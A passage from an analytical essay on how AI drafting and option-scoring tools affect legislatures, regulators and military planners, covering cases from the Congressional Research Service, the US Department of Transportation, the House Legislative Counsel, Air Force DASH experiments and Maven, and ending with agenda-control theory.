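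Nor did Donfried report how many first drafts by human analysts would have met the standard untouched. Consult's evaluators at least asked how often people agree with one another. And a pass rate does not settle whether the AI saved any time. Call the time an expert needs to write a text from scratch w, the time to check an AI draft c, and the time to repair it r. The draft saves the expert time when

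c + r < w

The 3% figure does not distinguish summaries that are quick to fix from those that are not. A summary with one wrong date fails the CRS standard, but an analyst could fix it in a minute. A summary that sounds right but misstates who is eligible for a benefit also fails, and finding the mistake may take as long as reading the bill and writing a new summary.

CRS has since changed its approach. Donfried told members that AI may not be able to write a summary "out of the gate", so her staff have split the job into steps to see which ones AI can do. Her example in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing* is a tool that identifies bills about to reach the floor, so that analysts can summarize those first. This use is modest, but it directly supports decisions by focusing analysts' work on bills that are about to get a vote. Most bills in the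 backlog never reach the floor, so clearing it would make Congress better informed about its own proposals but bring forward very few votes.

Some members' offices are not waiting for CRS. The committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, said in his opening remarks that Representative Keith Self's staff had built their own AI tool to summarise new bills. Donfried asked offices to come to CRS first. Some members will probably rely on the kind of AI summaries that CRS has tested and rejected.

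### Regulations in twenty minutes

The US Department of Transportation aims to have draft rules ready for White House review within 30 days, a target that depends on how much of the writing Google's Gemini model can do. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues in January 2026 that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes to produce, according to meeting notes that ProPublica obtained. A month earlier, a presenter demonstrating Gemini to staff said it could do 80 to 90% of the work of writing a rule, as one attendee remembered it. The 20-minute and 30-day figures are forecasts, and nobody has published a measurement that supports the 80 to 90% claim.

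In the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed it into Gemini, which returned something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. That text is the rule itself, and the rest of the notice is a preamble that explains and defends the rule and usually runs far longer. The percentage may therefore not reflect how much of the difficult work a model does, since it could write nine-tenths of the words in such a document and leave nearly all of the difficult choices to whoever writes the remaining tenth.

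The illustrative rule took 500 days, 60 of them for drafting. If Gemini cut drafting to 20 minutes and the draft needed no corrections, the rule would still take 440 days.

"We want good enough," Zerzan said, and he spoke of "flooding the zone". In the year after Trump returned to office, the department had a net loss of almost 4,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers. The plan would therefore produce more drafts when fewer people were able to find the mistakes in them. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the idea to having a high school intern write the rules. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try the tools with a good deal of scepticism, and warned that a lot of words do not necessarily make a good decision.

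By January 2026 the department had used AI on one aviation rule, which was still unpublished, according to a staff member briefed on it. Since then, the department does not appear to have identified any published rule as drafted by Gemini. There may be no such rules, or they may not be labelled. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency that cannot identify which paragraphs a model wrote will have some trouble explaining to a court why it included them.

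The United Arab Emirates made a larger promise in 2025, forecasting that AI would make its lawmaking 70% faster. If that means lawmaking would take 70% less time, then by Amdahl's law the stages that AI speeds up must have taken at least 70% of the cycle. They took 48% in the 500-day example, so the forecast would be impossible there even with instant AI. If it means the cycle would run at 1.7 times its old speed, the time would fall by 41%, which is just possible in that example. Lawmaking in the Emirates may also involve less waiting than in Washington, because the Emirati federal parliament is mainly advisory. There is no public measurement of the actual change.

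Albania's use is narrower and I think more promising than either,

 in that it gives the AI something to be right or wrong about. As a candidate for membership of the European Union, Albania has to bring its own law into line with the whole body of EU law, which means translating a huge quantity of text and finding every place where the two disagree. A lawyer can check a suggested mismatch by laying two provisions side by side. Even so, accession moves at the speed of negotiation, and every existing member state has to agree to let Albania in. A finished comparison removes one cause of delay, and Albania may find that it was not the longest.

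In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a review in which an AI tool scans the state's existing regulations and guidance for conflicts with statute, duplication and needless wording. State agencies had already passed his target of cutting a quarter of their requirements before the tool arrived, so the total reduction doesn't measure what the AI achieved. The tool produces a list of candidates for repeal, and an agency that wants to act on one still has to amend the rule. Vulcan Technologies, which makes the tool, is one of several companies selling AI tools to governments. Another, FiscalNote, says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government, according to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* The article also found no regulation requiring a human to draft legislative text, a gap that a proposal in California would fill.

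### The lawyers who repair the drafts

The fullest account of AI drafts reaching an expert office concerns the Office of the Legislative Counsel in the US House of Representatives, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. In August 2026, Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office legislation written with Claude and ChatGPT. He had spoken to eight current and former officials who had dealt with the office. One person who has advised the office said its lawyers spend longer repairing these drafts than they would need to write them from scratch. These details come from The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, which compared Politico's reporting with the office's testimony.

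In the terms used above, the claim is that c + r exceeds w. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and no one has published timings. Warren Burke, the head of the office, declined to comment for the article. But he had told appropriators in March 2026 that text from outside the office, "human or computer", often takes significantly longer to review and revise, and that the office was preparing for AI to add to its work in the near term. Burke and the anonymous adviser both describe AI as adding work, but only the adviser says that the drafts are worse than nothing.

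The 72% rise in requests that Politico cited covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress. It comes from Burke (2025), *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, and compares 5,623 requests with 3,271 in the same days two years earlier. Over the first thirteen months, the rise was only 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239, as The Next Web points out. Subtracting the 60-day figures from the thirteen-month totals shows that the office received about 17,600 requests after the first 60 days, about 6% fewer than the roughly 18,700 in the same stretch of the previous Congress.

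The number of bills was rising before ChatGPT appeared near the end of the 2021–22 Congress. Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 9,709 in 2021–22. In the next Congress they introduced 10,564, and the office prepared almost three times as many (30,494), along with 21,484 amendments. The number of attorneys grew from 68 in 2024 to 78, so requests per attorney have probably fallen a little.

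If AI is swamping the office, it must be doing so by making requests slower to handle, not more numerous. Slower handling would be enough. Suppose an office can check ten drafts a week and receives eight, and a quarter of the drafts begin to take a third longer to check. By the queue formula, the average time a draft spends there rises from half a week to about four-fifths of a week, even though the number of drafts arriving stays the same.

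The office has also become less experienced. Between 2018 and April 2025 it grew from 47 attorneys to 73, and their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. By Burke's latest figures, 58% have been there less than ten years. In his 2025 testimony he described a "training bottleneck", in which the experts in a field of law have to train newcomers while already behind with their own drafting. Overwork also cuts into the sessions in which attorneys and congressional staff draft together, which is how the office has mostly taught staff to read a bill. Staff who miss that teaching are less able to notice what is wrong with a chatbot's draft.

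One of the office's remedies, set up in 2025, is its first "formatting only" track, for clients who want their own wording laid out properly without a legal review. This frees attorneys for the clients who do want a review, but a member can also use it to introduce an AI-written bill that no lawyer has read. Introduction is only an early step toward enactment, and Politico found no entirely AI-written bill that either chamber had voted on. The known harm so far is the time attorneys spend on AI-written drafts.

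Members and lobbyists can draft with any tools they like, while the office's attorneys cannot use commercial AI, according to Charlotte Lee of the software company Granicus. Burke says a group of his staff is now evaluating Microsoft Copilot, which the House has authorised, for tasks such as legal research. The office already runs the Comparative Print Suite, which Lee helped to design. It shows how a bill would change existing law, and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence.

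### Why small drafting errors matter

Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that a chatbot has trouble telling whether a sum of money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". To a layperson, these are four ways of giving people $1,000. The table shows what each is worth to three American households. It assumes that the households qualify, that the money cannot be paid out beyond the tax owed unless the law says so, and that the grant is not taxable.

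| What the law provides | Owes no income tax | Owes several thousand dollars, top rate 12% | Owes far more, top rate 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction of $1,000 from taxable income | $0 | $120 | $370 |
| Exclusion of $1,000 received, so that it never counts as income | $0 | $120 | $370 |
| Credit of $1,000 against the tax bill | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Grant of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

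A deduction gives most to the richest household and nothing to the poorest, while a grant gives both the same amount. Adding the word "refundable" to a $1,000 tax credit raises the poorest household's benefit from nothing to $1,000, because the government then pays out any part of the credit that exceeds the tax owed. The choice also determines who runs the scheme. The tax authority handles a credit when people file their returns, while a grant needs an agency to take applications and usually needs Congress to vote the money. A member of Congress who asks a chatbot for "a bill to help families with $1,000 towards childcare" has specified none of this, so the chatbot will make these choices and write them up in confident legal prose.

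Definitions do similar damage. One person who works with the office described a bill that defined a state as one of the 50 states, which could exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. Such an error is hard to spot because each word is correct, and the reader has to know who is missing.

Wrong references are the third kind of error that Politico's sources mentioned. Most American bills amend the law through instructions to strike certain words from a numbered paragraph and insert others, rather than restating it. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* notes that a tax bill can be little more than a series of such snippets, which only a specialist can read in context. If the paragraph number is wrong, the bill changes the wrong text or nothing at all. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked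 with the office, compared bad citations to thousands of software bugs in the legal system.

Programmers can fix a bug the same afternoon, but correcting a mistake in a law usually takes another bill. Until that bill passes, officials and courts have to apply the words that Congress enacted. An AI draft that saves hours at the start can therefore lose time overall if it contains an error, because Congress may have to repeat the whole legislative process.

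### Would better models and better training fix it?

But models improve quickly, and many of these failures come from untrained people using general chatbots with no access to legal data. Aubrey Wilson, a former House committee staffer now at the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures with technology, made much of this case to appropriators before the CRS result came out, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026). She reports that in every training session she has run on Capitol Hill, staff say they feel behind and unsure what the rules allow. Approval of a new tool often takes more than a year, while the tools change every few months. She also thinks CRS is wrong to demand "100 percent accuracy or nothing", because no AI system can meet that standard and thousands of bills have no summary at all while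 CRS holds to it.

Some evidence supports the point about untrained users. In June 2026 an amendment summary from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it. She said that most staff use AI, that she had not used it for the amendment itself, and that she had told her staff to double-check. A trained person would have caught those words at a glance, and improving the model would not have helped. Burke's phrase "human or computer" is consistent with this. Lobbyists were sending Burke's office bad text long before 2022, so part of what people now call an AI problem is the older problem of amateurs drafting law, though AI lets many more of them do it fluently.

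The claim about legal data is plausible but mostly untested. Donfried said that CRS could train a model on legislative data to produce summaries if Congress paid for the platform. Wilson wants more AI in Congress but argues against funding custom models through multi-year contracts, because the models will be out of date on delivery. The British experience gives her argument some support. At its peak, 5,330 officials used Redbox, the UK government's own assistant for summarising documents and drafting briefings. The government stopped developing it once technology companies began selling secure versions of their products to departments.

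Besides using better data, a specialised tool can also be built to follow a particular rule. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a conservative group in the House, released a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) explains that the tool is meant to generate legislation that complies with the Senate's Byrd Rule, under which every provision in a certain kind of budget bill must affect the budget. The Senate decides whether the text complies, and no one has published an error rate for the tool.

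The government tests provide little evidence about how fast AI tools are improving. Consult's scores rose from 0.76 in Scotland to about 0.8 in the two later consultations, but the subjects, respondents and reviewers also changed, so the rise may not reflect any improvement in the software. The CRS test ran several models on the same task over two years, but without a separate score for each model, it doesn't show whether the later ones did better. Models have improved greatly since mid-2024, so the 3% figure may not apply to current ones. CRS plans to test five products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

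Better models will probably not reduce the three kinds of drafting error at the same rate. Software can already check a citation against the code, and a tool like the Comparative Print Suite stops when the reference fails. A stronger model should also account for Washington DC not being a state, and could flag the omission for the member to confirm. But no legal database contains the right choice between a credit and a grant. That choice depends on whom the member wants to help and how much they are willing to spend, which the member often has not thought about yet.

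According to TaxProf Blog, members of Congress used to settle a tax bill's policy in outline before any text was written. Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, then questioned their staff closely about what they had chosen, what would follow from it and how else they might do it. He and a colleague wrote the law only after that. In the mid-1990s the tax committee began to require legislative language before its members met to amend a bill, and over time the drafting and the policy came to develop together. A chatbot that turns one sentence into forty pages takes this further, because it produces the text when almost none of those questions have been asked.

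The same blog suggests using AI to question the staffer. A model could ask some of Hussey's questions, such as whether the credit should be refundable, whether the territories are included and what happens when the money runs out, and produce text only once it had the answers. The first draft would take longer, but Burke's attorneys would very likely spend less time on repairs. Nobody in Congress seems to have measured how much time this would save them.

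## Option sets generated and scored by AI

A member of Congress who wants to give families $1,000 could ask an AI model to compare a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant, estimate how each would affect different households, and rank them. The member would then have a pre-evaluated option set to choose from before anyone drafts a bill. But part of the choice would already be made in the ranking, because any ranking depends on a view of which households matter most.

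### From an aim to a short list

The health ministry's four options for handling the antibiotic shortage came from a seven-step process, and each step involved a value judgment.

| Step | In the antibiotic shortage | Where a value judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| State the aim and limits | Keep patients treated until supply returns, within a budget and the medicines act | Which aim to pursue, and which limits to treat as fixed |
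| Generate candidates | The AI lists forty courses of action | How far from usual practice to look |
| Discard the infeasible | It drops those that break a limit | How difficult something must be to count as impossible |
| Predict consequences | It estimates deaths, cost and delay | Whose losses to count, and how far ahead |
| Score | It turns the estimates into points | How many days of delay are as bad as one death |
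| Rank | It combines the points into a total | The weights, and the rule for combining |
| Show a few | The minister sees four options | How many to show, and whether to favour variety |

Predicting consequences is the most factual step, since the ministry can check later whether the imported drug arrived on the forecast day. The judgments in the other steps are easy to miss because they look technical. For example, an option that needs a new law is feasible within six weeks only if parliament would sit on a Saturday instead of keeping to its timetable. Software that drops the option relies on an assumption about parliament that the minister never sees, though the minister could have checked it by asking the party leaders.

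Scores also vary by chance. *Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper in the journal Strategy Science, cites work by Doshi and colleagues in which single AI evaluations of strategies could be erratic and biased, but combining many evaluations gave reliable results. A ministry could therefore have the AI score every option twenty times and use the average. Averaging would make the estimate of deaths more stable, but it could not determine how many days of delay are as bad as one death.

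### A balanced option that never wins

Suppose the ministry decides to import and has to share out its remaining stock while it waits. The AI gives each of three plans a score out of ten.

- A lets hospitals draw on the stock in the order they ask (speed 9, fairness 4).
- B gives each hospital a share based on its number of beds (speed 6, fairness 6).
- C has a panel of doctors compare patients across the whole country (speed 3, fairness 9).

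The usual way to rank the plans is by a weighted sum, w × speed + (1 − w) × fairness, where w is the weight on speed.

| Weight on speed | Weight on fairness | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.8 | A, B, C |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7 | 6 | 5.4 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | A, then B and C level |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 6.25 | 6 | 6.3 | C, A, B |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 6.6 | C, then A and B level |
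| 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 6 | 7.2 | C, B, A |

Changing the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 moves C from last place to first. If w is the first weight, A's total is 4 + 5w, C's is 9 − 6w, and B's is always 6. A and C tie at 6.27 when w is 5/11, or about 0.45. At any other weight one of them scores higher than that, so B never comes first.

B does worst when the weights are nearly equal. If an official values speed and fairness about equally and sets w to 0.45, B ranks last. If the system shows only the top two plans, the official sees the two extremes and may conclude that no compromise exists.

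The weighted sum is defensible when a decision can be split. Suppose the ministry distributes half the stock by plan A and half by plan C. If the scores simply average, the mixture gets 6 for speed and 6.5 for fairness, which beats B. But many decisions can't be split. A government cannot partly abolish a regulator, and tossing a coin between A and C gives a balanced average but always ends in one of the extremes.

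A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, but people who ask for balance often mean that neither score should be bad. Ranking each plan by its worse score puts B first with 6, ahead of A with 4 and C with 3. Small scoring errors can also change the result. If the AI had given B a 7 for fairness, B would have won under the weighted sum at every speed weight between 0.4 and 0.5. Nobody measures fairness to the nearest point, so B's rank depends on a score that could easily have been different.

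Showing the table of weights along with the ranking would fix much of this. It takes a minute to read, and tells the official that B exists, that A and C swap places near equal weights, and that B's rank depends on the adding rule. A table of discarded options would do the same for the earlier steps. Four of the ministry's thirty-six might look like this:

| Discarded option | Why the AI dropped it | What would bring it back |
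|---|---|---|
| Buy the drug from veterinary suppliers | The medicines act forbids it | An emergency change to the act |
| Send the sickest patients abroad | Cost exceeds the limit | More money from the treasury |
| Use an older drug with worse side effects | Too many predicted deaths | Better data on side effects |
| Borrow from the army's reserve | No record of such a reserve | A telephone call to the defence ministry |

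The last row is probably the most valuable, because a civil servant who once worked in the defence ministry may know that the reserve exists. Thirty-six such rows would take perhaps ten minutes to read, which is little time when the stock will last six weeks.

### Scoring two billion policies

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system whose weights the user can see and change. One of its test problems was political manipulation with generative AI. The researchers merged measures suggested by members of the public into a list of 31. A policy can include or leave out each measure, so there are 2³¹ possible policies, or just over two billion.

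Nobody can score all of those, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that starts with some combinations, keeps the better ones, mixes them and repeats. Each policy P gets the score

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is how much the policy seems to reduce the harm, C is its cost, D is how much the public wants it, and α, β and γ are the weights. To find M, a language model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the policy were in force. Another model, adjusted to match ratings by members of the public, judges how severe and how widespread the harm is in the old and new versions.

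Equal weights led to a few low-cost, popular measures, while putting most of the weight on reducing harm produced a long and varied list. So whether AI-scored options are varied or similar can depend on the weights as much as on the model.

The weak part is M, which measures how much milder a story becomes when a model rewrites it assuming a policy exists. The model can write a good outcome for a policy that would fail. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived, not actual, harm reduction, and they offer the results as a starting point for deliberation.

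The label "infeasible" also rests on opinion here. The research team rated the cost of each measure from 1 to 3, and a measure got a 4 if any one of them thought it legally or technically infeasible. Legal action against news organisations that spread fake news got a 4, though the public's average agreement with it was 5.8 out of 7. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so a different panel could well have judged it feasible. The ratings came from the public, the researchers and a language model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether officials would find the policies useful or decide sooner with them.

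### What the Air Force measured

Military planning has better figures on speed. In 2025 the US Air Force held three two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, in Las Vegas. Companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software for one part of an air battle manager's job, and serving battle managers tried it in simulated combat.

The first experiment, in April, was about which actions are possible and allowed when something appears on the battlefield. Crews ran one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an account by the unit's public affairs office. In July the software picked the best available weapon for a target. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*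 (U.S. Department of War, 2025) gives the official results. In September the software built whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route with the refuelling and jamming it would need (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). In May 2026, an event named MASH joined all three functions into one chain.

| Experiment | Speed | Number of options | Share judged usable |
|---|---|---|---|
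| DASH 1, April 2025 | Teams decided seven times faster | Three times as many valid ones | Errors about as common as among humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Under 10 seconds | Thirty times as many | Errors about as common as among humans; roughly 70% valid for one company |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | No figure published | 97% for the best software, 48% for humans |
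| MASH, May 2026 | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figure published | No figure published |

Reported speed-ups for DASH 2 range from 16 to 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, gave the lowest figure, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. That is 120 times faster for the batch and 400 times faster per option, the figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). All of these numbers describe how fast the software produced recommendations. When the time people spend using them is included, as in DASH 1 and the captain's account of MASH, the gain is five- to seven-fold.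 That is still large, but smaller, as Amdahl's law would predict when people still do the reading and choosing.

The gain measured in DASH 1 is probably a little too high, because every crew worked unaided first and had practised by the time it got the software. The MASH figure has the same problem, since the captain compared one week with the next. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis of the MASH data was still under way.

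The 97% against 48% in DASH 3 is the most striking result for quality, and it needs the most careful interpretation. It compares the best of several programs with the typical human result, and the Air Force has not published an average for the programs. Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training and an hour to solve them. The crews also had about 20 pages of new material to absorb beforehand, and people, unlike the software, forgot what they had read. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

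The company behind the best program had also cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and rewritten the guidance into a form its software could use. I expect a crew of veterans working on a familiar problem would do much better than 48%. But a government facing an emergency is often closer to the junior airman's position, so the result still has some relevance to it.

Some weak options are hard to spot. In DASH 2, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, where the sensor would work badly, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. DASH 3 did not settle whether later software avoids this error, because its simulation could not fully include weather. Staff added some weather effects by hand, such as closed airfields.

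"Usable" in these tests means that a plan would work, not that the crew chose the best plan. DASH measured faster production of options, more of them, and in the last round a higher share of workable ones. These results don't show whether anyone made better decisions, and the published figures leave out how the simulated battles ended. Decisions are also harder to grade when a commander has to trade one good thing for another. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an account of a later DASH event, reports Ohlund as saying that future experiments will include problems with no perfect answer, but it gives no figures for speed or quality.

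The published results also don't include a measure of variety. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds, too many for any crew to read. The 300 might have been different ideas or one idea with 300 take-off times. The crews saw a ranked list, so the ranking largely determined which options they considered. There is some evidence of breadth. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically send a surveillance aircraft to investigate something, while a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. The software's list could remind him of options from services he had never trained with.

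Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing a plan that people can carry out. If each step took equally long, which is only a guess, making one of them instant would shorten the whole process by less than 8%. MASH addressed this by combining several functions. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Ohlund said the aim was to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions" faster than before. A battle manager has no authority to order a cyber or space operation, so someone higher up still has to review the options and approve one.

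### Maven in exercises and in war

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main working tool of this kind. It combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, and uses AI to mark possible targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that when a user selects a target, the system can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them on time to strike, distance and fuel. The user therefore gets a set of options that have already been evaluated, for a narrow choice with criteria that are all easy to measure.

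The best-known figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its targeting system through a series of exercises. Its targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that directed urgent strikes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

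This is a hundredfold saving in labour at equal performance, not a hundredfold gain in speed. Probasco drew on interviews with people involved in the project and on one exercise that the research team observed in June 2023. The study describes how the army built the system and omits operational details unsuitable for publication, so outsiders cannot check what "matched" means.

Much of the time saved probably comes from bringing data together rather than from generating options. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering instantly, such an analyst would work about 33 times faster. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A ministry whose stock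 records, legal database and budget sit in separate programs might gain more from connecting them than from a list of AI-generated options.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest public test. CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before it existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the total above 13,000 by the thirty-eighth day, and cites senior officials as saying that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name the tools. The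 Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense (2026) specific examples of what Maven had done in the war.

The number of targets is well established, but how much Maven contributed to it is much less certain. Defense One (2026) lists six stages between a commander's request for options and the orders that units receive, and the second is a database of thousands of possible targets. Planners can build that database before a war starts, so much of the first day's work may have been done in advance, at an ordinary pace. More aircraft over Iran would also raise the count.

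A count of targets also doesn't measure their quality, because it includes mistakes as well as successes. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show that Maven chose the school.

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported that nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that the targeting systems are meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Former officials said the software had mostly done what it was programmed to do. If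 they are right, the failure lay in the first step, stating the aim. Maven helped the military choose targets and weapons, but the people who had started the war had to judge whether more strikes would end it.

Similar gains may be possible in slower planning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, examine ammunition supply and the daily planning of air missions, which has followed a 72-hour timetable for decades. They think AI could shorten that timetable, but they have not measured this. The main obstacle they found is that the necessary data are in slides and spreadsheets that differ from unit to unit. The best program in DASH 3 did well partly because somebody had dealt with that problem by hand.

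### Managers with a strategy problem

Choosing a strategy is closer to a minister's work than choosing a weapon is, and two experiments in Strategy Science tested people on strategy. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 348 people who had to make a strategic decision in limited time. Using a language model led people to consider the problem more broadly but less deeply, and to feel more overloaded with information. It did not improve their foresight, the ability to judge how a choice would turn out.

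This is a warning for anyone who wants AI to help people decide under pressure, because the AI was supposed to be most useful under the time limit. Kanis and colleagues measured the quality of thinking and found more material but no better judgment. A scored short list would spare people some of the reading that overloaded them, but it would do so by leaving things out on their behalf, which brings back the problem of plan B.

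*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a larger experiment, with 976 managers and slightly more encouraging results. Every participant learned the same method for building a strategy. One group then worked alone, another used the chatbot GPT-4o, and a third used a version of Aristotle, a purpose-built system, with three of its ten AI assistants. Experts rated the strategies. GPT-4o improved them modestly on average. Aristotle did not improve them on average, but it helped experienced managers without making them overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident in their strategies without producing better ones.

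GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to what a ministry would get today. The pattern among the managers may last longer, because people who know the business can tell which suggestions are good, and a better model does not give that knowledge to someone who lacks it. A minister new to the department may well be closer to the highly educated managers than to the experienced ones.

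The experiment measured the quality of a strategy, not the time it took or the variety of ideas. The paper cites a study by Boussioux and colleagues, who found that working with AI made people's solutions to creative problems better but not more original. If that carries over to government, a longer list from the same model may contain few new ideas. An agency could easily check this by having its staff write their own options before they see the AI's, then counting how many appear on only one of the two lists.

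## How the list of options and its wording steer the choice

Whoever prepares a choice for somebody else selects the options, their order and the default, and writes the descriptions. Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide which proposals people consider and in what order, and they worked out much of its theory in the 1970s. Psychologists have measured how defaults and wording affect choices. An AI that prepares pre-evaluated options would hold all of these powers, so both fields give some idea of how much it could influence a decision without formally making it.

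### The drafter and the fall-back

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes in which only one group may make a proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. For example, a school superintendent might put next year's budget to a local vote. If voters reject it, a fall-back applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The law usually sets the fall-back, and the proposer cannot change it.

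Suppose a committee is choosing a level of spending on a scale from 0 to 100, and each member prefers whatever lies closest to their own ideal. The median member wants 50, the present level is 20, and the official who writes the proposal wants 100. Everyone who wants more than 50 prefers 80 to 20, and the median member is indifferent because both are 30 points from 50. A proposal of 80 therefore just passes if an indifferent member votes yes. If members could have made their own proposals, the committee would have settled on 50 instead.

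Now suppose a crisis lowers the fall-back to 0. The median member, whose ideal is 50, would be no worse off at 100 than at 0, so the official can get the full 100. In general, if the median member's ideal is m and the fall-back q is below it, the highest proposal that can pass is 2m − q.

| What happens if the committee says no | Highest proposal that passes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 |
| 35 | 65 |
| 20 | 80 |
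| 10 | 90 |
| 0 | 100 |

Each point by which a crisis lowers the fall-back raises what the drafter can get by one point, so urgency strengthens the drafter. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to spend as much as possible on replacing a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one, even though the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how large the new one should be.

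A longer list does not solve the problem unless it includes an option near 50. If the official offers 80, 90 and 100 and the fall-back is 20, the committee appears to have a choice but still ends up at 80.

This matters for AI support because people want it most in emergencies, when the fall-back is at its worst. Faster drafting can also help the voters by weakening the drafter's position, but only if the drafter shares the draft early. In the antibiotic shortage, if a draft order reaches parliament on the first evening, hospitals still have six weeks of stock and members can reject it without harming anybody. If the ministry holds the same draft back until the fifth week, it can get almost any wording through.

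Oregon's school budget elections provide some evidence. Until 1987, the fall-back if voters rejected a district's budget was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that the net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. A government could copy this by writing tolerable stopgaps into law in advance. If a standing licence let hospitals import a missing drug for 90 days, and members valued that at 35 on the scale, the most a ministry could extract in a shortage would fall from 100 to 65.

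The formula gives an upper limit rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the drafter knows what the median member wants, that the committee votes once, and that nobody can offer amendments. Rosenthal (2012) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A committee that can add its own options is in a much better position than the one in the example.

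### A chain of votes

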